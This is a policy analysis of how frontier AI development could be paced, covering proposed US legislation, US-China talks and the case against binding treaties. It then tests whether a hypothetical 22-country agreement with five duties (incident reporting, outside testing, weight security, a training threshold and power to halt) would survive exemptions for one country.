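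"Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter, not a draft rule. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Such control could apply in one country or in many, and countries would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

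Amodei's November essay is more specific. It proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days.

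A foreign exemption from the waiting period could let a foreign competitor get ahead. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model with help from the last one. In two years it completes about six models with no wait, between five and six with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 75-day wait. A foreign competitor with no wait could therefore get two generations ahead of a company legally required to wait 75 days. The real gap would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

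### The case against binding treaties

Some researchers think a binding treaty is the wrong aim for now. Scholefield and colleagues summarise their argument that a treaty is unrealistic because countries compete with each other and regulate AI differently, and because ratification is slow. These critics would rather strengthen existing institutions, technical standards and voluntary promises. Voluntary rules are also easier to correct, which matters while the science of testing is immature.

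Recent diplomacy supports part of this argument. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent then said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries did this without a treaty, while ratification of the Council of Europe's convention has been slow.

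However, the informal agreements don't yet require much. Days before the November summit, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, two gaps noted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The White House accord is voluntary too. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

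Other critics object to strict rules in any form. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation to control AI and wouldn't allow it, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Amodei supports regulation but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Even Amodei's more moderate plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

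The fear of falling behind is a strong argument against a treaty that only one side obeys, but a much weaker one if each side can verify that the other is complying. Part of this disagreement is therefore about whether verification would work.

### An agreement with five duties

No government has proposed the following agreement, and the judgments about it are analysis rather than findings. Suppose that 22 countries join. Two of them, A and B, have the leading developers, and the other 20 host data centres or buy AI services. Every country must make its developers

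- report serious incidents,
- let outsiders test their most advanced models before using or selling them,
- protect the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone needs to run a copy,
- get approval for training above a compute threshold, and
- stop training or using a model when the government orders a halt.

Country A asks for special treatment on one duty at a time. The table shows whether the common baseline would survive.

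| Duty | Two-year delay for A | Equivalent alternative | Full exemption for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Outside testing | No | Yes, if A and B check each other's testers | No |
| Security of weights | No | Yes | No |
| Training threshold | No | Only if models must meet both tests | No |
| Power to halt | Only if A already has emergency powers | Yes | No |

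**Incident reporting.** If A opts out, the others lose warnings about some of the most advanced models but still receive each other's. Each report is useful by itself, so if A delays, the others lose two years of its reports and little else. A private channel between A and B could replace public reports if it covered the same incidents and they passed the lessons on to the other 20 countries. But an exemption could spread, because B has little reason to reveal its failures to a rival that reveals none. If B also stops reporting, "partly" will be too generous.

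**Outside testing.** An exemption would let A's developers use and sell models that no outsider had examined. Importing countries could test the models on sale, but not those that A's companies use only internally. A delay would have the same effect for two years. A's own public institute could adequately replace foreign testers if A and B let each other repeat some of the tests. But the science may not be good enough to tell whether two tests are equivalent. Two institutes might agree that a model is safe because both missed the same danger.

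**Security of weights.** If someone steals a model's weights during the delay, A can't get them back by complying later, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. How A protects the weights matters much less, provided independent experts try to break in and fail. A already wants to keep valuable models from its rivals, but a duty to secure weights is still needed because some developers, notably in China, publish theirs for anyone to download. A strict duty would forbid this for the most advanced models and might keep China out of the agreement. The drafters could exempt models that pass a danger test, but nobody could recall a published model if the test was wrong.

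Suppose A delays accepting the training threshold for two years, and its developers start at the threshold and quadruple their training compute each year. When the delay ends, their largest training runs use 16 times the threshold, and they keep the models they have already trained. B would probably refuse to hold back in the meantime. It could protect itself by accepting the threshold only from the day that A does.

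A might instead offer to regulate models by their measured abilities. That rule and the compute threshold would each cover some models that the other missed, as with the European and Japanese versions of the car test, so A would have to require approval for any model covered by either. A could reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, exempting A from the compute threshold does less harm than the table suggests, but the threshold also gives everyone less protection.

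**Power to halt.** Most governments can probably already shut down a data centre in an emergency. If A's government can, a delay while it writes a new law is tolerable. It also doesn't matter much whether a court, a ministry or a regulator gives the order, as long as that body can act within hours. But a full exemption would leave the other countries with no agreed grounds for asking A to stop a dangerous training run.

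A might accept the duty in full and still never use the power, especially if it thinks it is winning a race. The MIRI draft would deal with this by letting an international agency order a pause in training. But A's rivals might then use the agency to hold A back, which would give A a good reason not to join.

The duties also depend on each other. The training threshold determines which models need testing, tests and incident reports give a government grounds to order a halt, and a halt achieves little once someone has stolen the weights. If A delays testing for two years, it will have less evidence to justify a halt, even though it has accepted the duty to order one. Drafters could reduce the damage by linking the options, for example letting a country delay testing only if it accepts a lower training threshold until testing begins.
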